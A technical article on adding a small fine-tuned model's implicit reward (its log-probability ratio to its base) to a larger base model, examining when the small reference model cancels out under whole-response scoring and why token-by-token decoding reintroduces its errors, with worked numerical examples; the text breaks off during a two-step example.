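# Adding a small model's implicit reward to a larger base model: how far the result depends on the small reference model

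## The small model's reward and the larger model it is added to

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. Pretraining on a very large and varied body of text produces a base model, which writes fluently but often fails to answer questions. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into a tuned model, such as a chat assistant, by training it further on far less data: example answers to imitate, people's choices between pairs of answers, or a score to increase through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a very large model takes a lot of computing power, and outsiders cannot do it when the owner keeps the model's parameters private.

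Since 2023 several research groups have tried to save computation by fine-tuning a small model and transferring the effect to a large one. The method uses three models: a small base model, a fine-tuned version of it, and a large base model that has not been fine-tuned. For each possible response, one calculates the factor by which fine-tuning changed the small model's probability of producing it, then multiplies the large model's probability by the same factor. The theory behind the method treats the logarithm of that factor as a reward. Because this reward measures change relative to the small base model, it may also transfer that model's gaps in knowledge, and how much one can trust the result depends on how far it does so.

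The calculations use log-probabilities. A model produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these probabilities. This product is tiny for any response of normal length, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and an increase of about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) means that the response has become twice as probable.

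### Tuning under a penalty

Reinforcement learning on a language model nearly always includes a charge for straying from the starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early case. Its authors asked people to pick the best of four continuations, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and fine-tuned a language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw responses from the model in training, take each one's log-probability under that model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and average. The answer is zero if the two models agree on everything and positive otherwise. The full objective is

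$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a positive number that sets how heavy the penalty is.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring response. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

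With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward and dividing by whatever makes the total come to one:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

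Substituting this into the objective for a given prompt gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. So $\pi^{*}$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the reward is one point higher for one of them. At the optimum, the odds in favour of that response are about 1.1 to 1 with $\beta=10$, 2.7 to 1 with $\beta=1$, and 22,000 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. This reading suits a transplant, which keeps the evidence and swaps the prior. They also note that the optimum may be a distribution that no actual network can represent, so a real training run approximates it at best.

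### Reading the reward back out of a tuned model

Take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^{*}$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels whenever one compares two of them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any such per-prompt constant to a reward leaves the optimal model unchanged. They used the rearrangement to fit a model directly to people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model. For a transplant the useful part is what remains when the constant goes, the implicit reward:

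$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

Every tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning. If we insert $\hat r$ as the reward in the formula for the optimum, the $\beta$ cancels, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the two copies of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving $\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}$. Its probabilities already sum to one, so $Z(x)=1$.

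The proof does need a condition on the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues assume that it gives every response a probability above zero. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the same algebra to another class of generative model, requires only that the reference give some probability to everything the tuned model can produce. Otherwise the denominator of the ratio would be zero for some outputs.

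Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) rely on this generality in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. One of the chat models from which they compute implicit rewards is Vicuna, which was trained to imitate conversations that users had with ChatGPT and then shared. That training used no reward function, but the log-ratio can still be computed.

The scale of the reward is a matter of convention, because multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses this to divide out $\beta$ and treat the plain log-ratio as the reward under a penalty of weight one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) also set $\beta=1$ throughout the conference version of their paper. A tuned model alone thus determines its reward only up to a positive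 scale and a per-prompt constant.

This identity is true by construction, so it is not evidence that the reward is the one the developers intended. Every change that fine-tuning made to the probabilities goes into $\hat r$, including accidental ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They took a model tuned on preference data, sampled several answers to each prompt, and labelled the answer with the highest implicit reward the winner and the one with the lowest the loser. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer. Chen and colleagues think the bias probably started with annotators who favoured wordy answers. They had to subtract a length penalty from the reward before the ranking was fit for further training.

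### The transplant formula and its two origins

Now put the small pair's implicit reward into the same objective, but make the large base model the reference. With $\beta=1$ the optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{transplant}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In logarithms this is an addition and a subtraction. Using Meta's Llama 2 family as an example, Mitchell and colleagues start with the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base model, add those of the 7-billion chat model and subtract those of the 7-billion base model. They call the difference between the two small models' log-probabilities the "behavior delta". The normaliser $Z(x)$ no longer equals one, because the small base model in the denominator does not cancel the large base model in the numerator.

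One can aim for this distribution either by reweighting the large model's probabilities as it generates text, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or by fine-tuning it with $\hat r$ as the reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the second approach, training one model on the log-ratio between another model after reinforcement learning and that same model before it. The first approach is hard to carry out exactly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and nobody can compute it. Decoding methods instead apply the ratio to one token at a time and normalise at each step, which only approximates the distribution.

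Two groups developed the formula independently, about three months apart. Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford published emulated fine-tuning in October 2023. They mainly wanted to know which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. The formula combines the two stages at different model sizes, so they could vary the size used for one stage while holding the other fixed. They also used the formula in reverse, adding a large pair's reward to a small base model.

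In January 2024, Liu, Han and colleagues presented proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Their aim was more practical. They wanted to match a directly tuned large model without changing or seeing the large model's parameters. The method needs only the large model's output scores and a vocabulary that all three models share. It adds and subtracts logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. At each step, a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by a single constant. Normalisation removes this constant, so the two groups' token-by-token rules are the same. Liu and colleagues describe the Stanford paper as contemporary work built on the same equation.

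Both groups trace their method to *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which steered GPT-2 away from toxic language with two fine-tuned models, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. It multiplied GPT-2's probability for each next token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to a power $\alpha$. For toxicity it used $\alpha=2$, which is equivalent to doubling the reward or halving $\beta$. The later methods replace the anti-expert with the untuned small model, so the ratio measures how fine-tuning changed one model, and we can interpret it as that model's implicit reward.

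*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives perhaps the simplest account of the idea. A directly tuned large model's scores equal its base scores plus the difference that tuning made. Finding that difference requires tuning the large model, so the difference between a small tuned model and its base is used instead. This substitution is exact only if fine-tuning would produce the same log-ratio between tuned and base models at both sizes, up to a per-prompt constant.

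### A worked example

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. In their account, the small base model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two cities, because it doesn't reliably answer the question asked and lacks the fact. The small tuned model answers with a place but does not favour the correct one. The large base model has the facts right but still tends to give the year. The numbers below are invented to fit that description, with the year and the two cities as the only possible answers.

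| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Implicit reward | Large base | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.033 | −3.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Right city | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | +0.90 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Wrong city | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | +0.90 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each figure in the last column is the large base model's probability times the ratio. For the right city, this is 0.36 × 2.45 = 0.88. The products happen to sum to one here because the large base model splits its probability between the year and the cities in the same proportion as the small one. In general they do not, and one has to divide each product by their total.

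The reward lowers the year's probability from 0.60 to 0.02. It does not affect the choice between the cities, because both have the same reward. The transplant gives the correct city nine times the probability of the other because the large base model already did.

Liu and colleagues suggest an equivalent way to group the terms, which multiplies the small tuned model's probabilities by the ratio of the large base model's probabilities to the small base model's. The right city then goes from 0.49 to 0.88 because the large base model assigns it 1.8 times the probability that the small base model does, and the wrong city falls from 0.49 to 0.10 because the large base model assigns it a fifth of the probability. Under this grouping, a transplant corrects the small tuned model wherever the two base models differ. The correction is right when the difference comes from the large model's better knowledge.

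### Three things "carries over" can mean

A claim that the small model's reward carries over to the large model could mean that it ranks the large model's responses in the same order as the reward the developers intended. In the example, it does so if they wanted an answer of the right kind, a place for a question about place, but not if they wanted true answers, because it scores the two cities equally. Chen and colleagues use an implicit reward in this way, to judge finished answers, although they apply it to the model it came from and not to a larger one.

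A stronger claim is that the transplant reproduces the directly tuned large model. Suppose direct fine-tuning would have raised the probability of the right city to 0.97 (another invented number), since a model that has already learned the fact can be trained to state it with high probability. The transplant reaches only 0.88. To match exactly, it would have to give every response the same probability as the directly tuned model does, and a correct ranking does not guarantee that.

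The weakest claim is that the transplant beats the small tuned model. In the example it does, 0.88 to 0.49, and the large base model's knowledge explains all of the gain. The byte-level paper reports a result of this kind. A Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, combined with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, consistently outperformed both the Llama base model alone and the small tuned model. Such a result shows that the combination is useful, but not whether the small reward was a good guide for the larger model or merely did little harm.

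Published scores can make the last two claims hard to tell apart, because not all the scores use the same zero point. Mitchell and colleagues set the small tuned model at 0 and the directly tuned large model at 1. Liu and colleagues measure from the large base model, reporting the share of its gap to the directly tuned large model that the transplant closes. If the large base model scores 5 on a task, the small tuned model 60, the transplant 65 and the directly tuned large model 80, the transplant scores 0.25 on the first measure and closes 80% of the gap on the second.

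## Conditions for transfer when whole responses are scored

If developers tune both models with the same reward and KL coefficient, and the small model reaches the optimum, tuning changes both base models by the same log-ratio, apart from the per-prompt constant. The transplant then matches the directly tuned large model exactly, however limited the small model's knowledge is.

### Why the small reference model can cancel out

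Suppose the small tuned model is the exact optimum for a reward $r$ and coefficient $\beta$, with the small base model as reference. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reward gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_{\mathrm{small}}(x).$$

On the right-hand side the small base model affects only $Z_{\mathrm{small}}(x)$, which is a single number for each prompt. Now multiply the large base model's probabilities by the ratio:

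$$\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{Z_{\mathrm{small}}(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The transplant divides these products by their total over all responses. The factor $1/Z_{\mathrm{small}}(x)$ is the same for every response, so it cancels, leaving $\pi_{\mathrm{large}}\exp(r/\beta)$ divided by its own normaliser. This is the optimum for the large base model under the same $r$ and $\beta$, so the transplant and ideal direct tuning give every response the same probability.

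In an example with invented numbers, a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reward is $2\beta$ higher for the right one. The small base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10, and the large base model gives it 0.60.

| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Transplant | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.51 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
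| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

After tuning, the small model still gives the wrong answer more than half the time. Its tuned-to-untuned probability ratios still match the reward exactly, because the ratio for the right answer (4.51) divided by the ratio for the wrong answer (0.61) is 7.39, or $e^2$, the factor implied by the reward.

The Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues makes this less surprising. Suppose a doctor estimates a 10% chance that a patient has a disease, then raises it to 45% after a test. A second doctor, who started at 60%, hears only those two figures. She can work out that the test multiplied the odds by 7.4 and apply that factor to her own odds to get 92%. The first doctor's poor starting estimate doesn't affect her result. In the same way, dividing the small tuned model (the posterior) by the small base model (the prior) gives the likelihood,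 up to a constant, and one can apply a likelihood to any prior. Korbak and colleagues consider only one prior. Mitchell and colleagues cite this Bayesian account as one of two justifications for treating the log-ratio as a separate component that can be moved.

The second doctor's calculation is sound only if the test means the same thing for both doctors and she has not already counted the result. Both conditions have counterparts in fine-tuning.

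### What the proof assumes

The proof uses one reward function $r$ for both model sizes. If the developers would have given the large model a different reward, the transplant's log-odds between two responses are wrong. The error is the amount by which the reward gap between the responses differs under the two reward functions, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a difference of half a point changes the odds by a factor of about 150. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same score whichever model wrote the answer. But if the developers reward a model for declining questions that it can't answer, the best response to a hard question may be "I don't know" from the small model and the answer from the large one.

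The small model also has to reach the optimum, and the usual signs of successful training don't show that it has done so on the responses that matter for transfer. The objective's shortfall from its maximum, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$, averages the errors in log-probability over responses sampled from the model being trained, so errors on rare responses barely affect it. Suppose a response should have a probability of one in a million after tuning, but the small tuned model gives it one in ten thousand. This lowers the objective by less than $0.0004\beta$, which is too little to notice. After the transplant, the error still multiplies the odds of that response by 100, and the large base model may already give it a high probability.

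A related problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour by assuming the expert is pursuing it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when such a reward still leads to good behaviour after the environment's dynamics change. They assume a regulariser that, like the KL penalty, keeps every action's probability above zero. An expert's exact behaviour then determines the reward up to "potential shaping", which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which behaviour is best. Transfer to arbitrary new dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant, and a single expert's behaviour generally does not determine it that precisely.

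When we score whole responses, each response is a single step, so no reward can move between steps. The only remaining ambiguity is the per-prompt constant, which the transplant cancels. This simplification does not apply to token-by-token use, which has many steps.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then show how much depends on exactness, using an example with two states and two actions. The expert is rewarded for being in one of the states. In one training environment the actions have no effect on which state comes next, and in the other they have almost none, so the experts' behaviour fits the true reward and its exact negative almost equally well. Someone who recovers the negative and moves to an environment where actions do control the next state falls about 4.81 short of the best achievable value. The example shows that a reward can fit the observed behaviour nearly perfectly and still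 be useless in another environment, but it is only an analogy for a transplant, which keeps the environment and changes the reference model.

Transfer also assumes that the reference model gives every possible response a nonzero probability. Language models formally meet this condition because softmax never outputs an exact zero, but this is not enough in practice, since reinforcement learning tests the reward only on responses that the model samples. If a response has a probability of one in a billion and training draws a million samples for the prompt, the chance that it ever appears is about 0.1%. Training still shifts the probability of a response that is never sampled, because the same parameters determine every response's probability, but that shift does not measure the response's reward.

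Inverse reinforcement learning also has an extreme version of this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a class of training data that does not distinguish between certain rewards. A reward learned from such data can have any value for every state and action where the new environment's dynamics differ from the old. The reward for responses that the small model never samples is somewhat better constrained, because a network generalises from similar responses that it did sample. How well it generalises can't be derived from the algebra and has to be tested.

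Because the reward's scale is a matter of convention, the two checkpoints, meaning the small model's saved parameters before and after tuning, determine $r/\beta$ but neither $r$ nor $\beta$. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* makes this point about its own training signal, whose size depends on both unknowns. If the aim is to match direct tuning at the same $\beta$, the missing number does no harm, because $r/\beta$ is all that the formula needs. It matters once the large model ought to have a coefficient of its own. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, derive the general form. With a coefficient $\lambda$ for the large model, the optimum is

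$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\lambda}.$$

Zhu and colleagues write the exponent as $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the only setting to tune. In the example above, the right answer has a probability of 0.80 with an exponent of 0.5, 0.92 with an exponent of 1, and 0.99 with an exponent of 2.

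A developer may have ordinary reasons to want different coefficients for the two models. In that example, tuning moves the small model 0.41 nats from its base (nats are the units of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The same $\beta$ moves the large model only 0.26 nats, because it already favoured the right answer. A developer who allowed both models the same divergence would choose a lower coefficient for the large one, and a plain transplant would then change the large model too little. Some training methods avoid this choice by adjusting the coefficient during training.

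When whole responses are scored, the three models only need to be able to score the same texts, because the proof sums over responses rather than tokens. Matching vocabularies are therefore less of a requirement than most descriptions of the method suggest. Strictly, the probability of a text is the sum over all the token sequences that produce it, and there are often several. A method that adds scores one token at a time does need a shared vocabulary or a conversion such as the byte-level method.

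### Supervised fine-tuning run to convergence

Many tuned models were trained without a reward that developers could have held fixed across sizes. Korbak and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning on example answers amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training data to the model. This objective has no penalty for leaving the base model, so with enough data, capacity and training, the model converges to the data distribution wherever it started. The argument below assumes this limit. It does not come from a published source and uses only the definitions already given.

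Write $p$ for the data distribution. The small pair's ratio is then $p/\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}$, which is above one where the small base model gave an answer too little probability and below one where it gave too much. In other words, it measures the small base model's errors. Multiplying the large base model by this ratio gives, for any two answers,

$$\text{log-odds}_{\mathrm{transplant}}=\text{log-odds}_{p}+\left(\text{log-odds}_{\mathrm{large}}-\text{log-odds}_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}\right).$$

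A large model tuned directly on the same data would match $p$, so the term in brackets, which contains the whole difference between the two base models, is entirely error. When the tuning instead maximises a fixed reward under a KL penalty, the transplant also contains this difference, but so does the directly tuned large model.

Suppose the data contain answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. The small base model gives each answer half the time, and the large base model already matches the data.

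| Answer | Data | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Transplant | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The products of the large base probabilities and the ratios are 0.98 and 0.18, and dividing by their total of 1.16 gives 0.84 and 0.16. Direct tuning would have left the large model unchanged. The transplant instead applies a correction that the large model did not need, in effect counting the same evidence twice. The error can also go the other way. A large base model that started at 0.40 for answer A would end at 0.61, short of the 0.70 in the data.

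The small tuned model is still the optimum for its own implicit reward, $\log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}})$, but that reward depends on the small base model. After the same training, the large model would also be the optimum for its own implicit reward, but this would be a different reward, $\log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{large}})$, which is zero for both answers in the table.

Real supervised fine-tuning stops well short of this limit. Developers often make only a few passes over the examples, and most prompts that users send are not in the data, so the model has no data distribution to converge to for those prompts. Partial training reduces the error but does not remove it. If training moved each model's log-odds only halfway towards the data, the transplant would give answer A a probability of 0.78, and the directly tuned large model would remain at 0.70.

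Overshoot can also look like an improvement. If A is the correct answer, a benchmark that counts correct answers will score the transplant above the directly tuned model, even though the transplant has moved further from the data. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the small reference model has cancelled out. The distinction matters for the results of Mitchell and colleagues, who used Vicuna and Falcon chat models trained by supervised fine-tuning on conversations. The Llama 2 chat models they used were trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so part of their training is closer to the favourable case.

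### How much a change of base model can alter the result

Real pairs of models will fit neither of the exact cases above, so it would be useful to have a guarantee that small departures from them have small effects. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) provide one for a variant of the method in *Portable Reward Tuning*. They use a separate network to output a reward for each possible label or next token, add these rewards to a frozen base model's log-probabilities, and train the network with the usual supervised loss. They then attach the trained network to a different base model with the same vocabulary or set of labels.

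Their Proposition 3.1 states that fine-tuned models and rewards correspond one to one, so training the reward loses nothing compared with training the model. As printed, the proposition requires the rewards to average one under the base model, $\mathbb{E}[r]=1$. This must be a slip. The reward in question is the log-ratio, and its average under the base model is minus the KL divergence from the base model to the tuned one. It can never be positive, so no fine-tuned model would qualify. The condition that the algebra supports is $\mathbb{E}[\exp r]=1$:

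$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y\mid x)=1.$$

With that correction, the proposition holds if the base model assigns nonzero probability to every response the tuned model can produce. The condition only fixes the per-prompt constant.

Proposition 3.2 is the guarantee. Call the two base models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the models that result from adding the same reward to each $\pi_1^r$ and $\pi_2^r$. Suppose that

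$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\max_y\exp r(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1}\left[\exp r(x,y)\right]}\le C.$$

Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1^r\,\|\,\pi_2^r)$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Adding the reward to $\pi_1$ multiplies each probability by $\exp r$ divided by the average of $\exp r$, so the constant $C$ caps the factor by which tuning raises the probability of any response.

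The printed proof has a gap. It splits the divergence into the logarithm of a ratio of normalisers and a weighted sum of $\pi_1\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over the responses. It then bounds the sum by replacing every weight with $C$, which is valid only if no term is negative. But a term is negative whenever $\pi_2$ gives a response more probability than $\pi_1$ does. For example, if the base models have probabilities 0.50/0.50 and 0.45/0.55, and the reward's weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.055, about seven times the claimed bound of $C\varepsilon=0.0075$.

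The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Let $V$ be the total variation distance between the base models, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

- The negative terms of the unweighted sum add up to at most $V$ in size. The positive terms therefore add up to at most $\varepsilon+V$, and the weighted sum is at most $C(\varepsilon+V)$.
- The logarithm of the ratio of normalisers is at most $CV$.
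- Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives $V\le\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$.

Adding these up gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1^r\,\|\,\pi_2^r)\le C\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right),$$

which is still of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for small $\varepsilon$. The original proof also applies Pinsker's inequality to the divergence in the opposite direction from the one it assumes to be small. This is harmless, because total variation is the same in both directions.

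The proposition limits the distance between the transplant and the model that the reward came from. In the example with the right and wrong answers, the small tuned model and the transplant are 0.72 nats apart. All of that distance is desirable, because the transplant exactly equals the directly tuned large model. A guarantee that the transplant stayed close to the small tuned model would also guarantee that it had gained little from the large model's knowledge.

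The same bound is more useful for supervised fine-tuning run to convergence. Both directly tuned models then match the data, so the distance from the small tuned model equals the distance from the directly tuned large one. In the 70/30 example, the bound is 0.71 nats and the actual error is 0.07. Chijiwa and colleagues train with a supervised loss, so their setting is closer to this case than to the reinforcement-learning one.

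The bound is also loose when the base models differ much, as they nearly always do over whole responses. Chijiwa and colleagues apply it to a single label or next token. KL divergence adds up along a response, so two base models that differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token are 20 nats apart after 200 tokens. The constant in the bound grows even faster. If tuning raises the probability of each token in a 200-token response by 10%, it raises the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 190 million. With those figures, the bound allows a divergence of several billion nats.

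Statisticians have studied the same problem as the sensitivity of a Bayesian conclusion to its prior. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) proves that if the prior changes and the likelihood stays fixed, the total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most $2/Z$ times the distance between the priors, where $Z$ is the average likelihood under the original prior. If we scale the likelihood so that its largest value is one, $1/Z$ equals $C$. In the 70/30 example, the bound is 0.56 and the actual distance is 0.14. In the example with the right and wrong answers, the bound is 4.5, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds one.

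For KL divergence, Sprungk gives a bound proportional to the average of the divergences in the two directions, with no square root, as long as the priors are close enough. So the square root in Proposition 3.2 makes its bound too loose when the base models are similar. For the 0.50/0.50 and 0.45/0.55 base models, the two tuned models are only 0.004 nats apart, slightly closer than the base models.

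Sprungk's bounds loosen as the posterior concentrates on fewer possibilities, which suggests that the posterior becomes more sensitive to the prior. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) add lower bounds and conclude that this sensitivity generally does increase. Their upper bound for KL divergence again contains a square root when the priors are close, and they leave finding a sharp bound to future work. In a transplant, the posterior concentrates when $\beta$ is small or the reward differences are large, so heavier tuning should usually make the outcome depend more on the base model.

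This does not happen in every case. If the reward for the right answer is raised from $2\beta$ to $10\beta$ in the earlier example, both tuned models give it a probability above 0.999, because both base models gave it a non-negligible probability. But if the small base model had given it a probability of one in a hundred million, the same reward would raise that to only about 0.0002 in the small tuned model. Sprungk describes the general problem, which is that two priors can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still lead to almost completely different posteriors if one leaves out the region around the true value. In the exact formula, the small pair's ratio would still boost the right answer by a factor of 22,000 relative to the others, and the transplant would be correct. But in an actual training run, the small model would probably never have sampled that answer, so the reward could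 not have raised its probability.

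## Why token-by-token use brings in the small model's expectations

The small base model drops out of the whole-response formula because all responses to a prompt share one normaliser. A decoder that adds the small pair's log-ratio to each next token must normalise at every step, and the normaliser differs between prefixes. The small base model therefore affects the result even if the small tuned model is the exact optimum for the right reward.

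### What a token's log-ratio measures

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the writing of a response as a series of decisions, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. They show that at the optimum a token's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, equals any reward for that token plus the change it makes in the soft value of the prefix. In most reinforcement learning on language models the reward arrives only at the end. If we count the soft value of a finished response as its reward divided by $\beta$, the identity becomes

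$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}tuned}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(a\mid s)}=V_{\mathrm{small}}(sa)-V_{\mathrm{small}}(s),\qquad V_{\mathrm{small}}(s)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{small\text{-}base}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and $sa$ is the same text with token $a$ added. We can estimate $V_{\mathrm{small}}(s)$ by having the small base model finish the response many times, exponentiating each reward divided by $\beta$, averaging the results, and taking the logarithm. A token gets a positive log-ratio if it improves the small base model's prospects, that is, if $V_{\mathrm{small}}(sa)$ is greater than $V_{\mathrm{small}}(s)$.

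Rafailov and colleagues define the soft value one step at a time, as the log of a sum over next tokens weighted by the base model's probabilities. Substituting the definition into itself until the response ends gives the average over completions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the averaged form directly in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They also show that $\beta$ times the soft value lies between the average and the maximum reward over the base model's completions, close to the average when $\beta$ is large and close to the maximum when $\beta$ is small.

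The base model writes the completions, even though the tuned model is the one that will be used. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) explains that completions from the optimal tuned model give the same number if one averages them pessimistically instead of optimistically. The average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the base model is one divided by the average of $\exp(-r/\beta)$ under the tuned model. Both calculations use a small model's completions.

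The log-ratios over a whole response add up to $r(x,y)/\beta-V_{\mathrm{small}}(x)$, because each intermediate soft value is added once and subtracted once. The remaining soft value, $V_{\mathrm{small}}(x)$, is the per-prompt constant $\log Z_{\mathrm{small}}(x)$ from the earlier formula.

A single step has no such cancellation. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, work out what one should add to a base model's logits at each step to sample exactly from the KL-penalised optimum. The answer is the soft value of each possible next prefix, with the base model being steered writing the rest. For a transplant that would be $V_{\mathrm{large}}(sa)$, but the small pair supplies $V_{\mathrm{small}}(sa)$. The resulting error in the log-odds of token $a$ against token $b$ is

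$$\left[V_{\mathrm{small}}(sa)-V_{\mathrm{large}}(sa)\right]-\left[V_{\mathrm{small}}(sb)-V_{\mathrm{large}}(sb)\right].$$

The error is zero if the large model's soft value is higher than the small model's by the same amount after every possible next token. A small model that is equally worse at every continuation therefore causes no error, but one that is good at different continuations from the large model does.

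Mitchell and colleagues call their decoding rule a "per-timestep approximation" of the whole-response normaliser, and compare it with other "temporally greedy" methods. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later identified the quantity that such decoders add at each step as the small tuned model's advantage, which is how much a token's value exceeds the value of the current prefix. They present this as a link to decoding methods that train a separate model to estimate values. But a larger model can have a different advantage for the same token.

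### A two-step example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model answers a mathematics question in two tokens. The first token is either A, which begins an algebraic solution, or B, which begins a search through cases. The second token gives a correct or a wrong answer. Both base models choose A and B with probability 0.5 each. After A, the small base model answers correctly 10% of the time and the large one 90% of the time. After B, both answer correctly 50% of the time. The exponentiated reward $\exp(r/\beta)$ is 10 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

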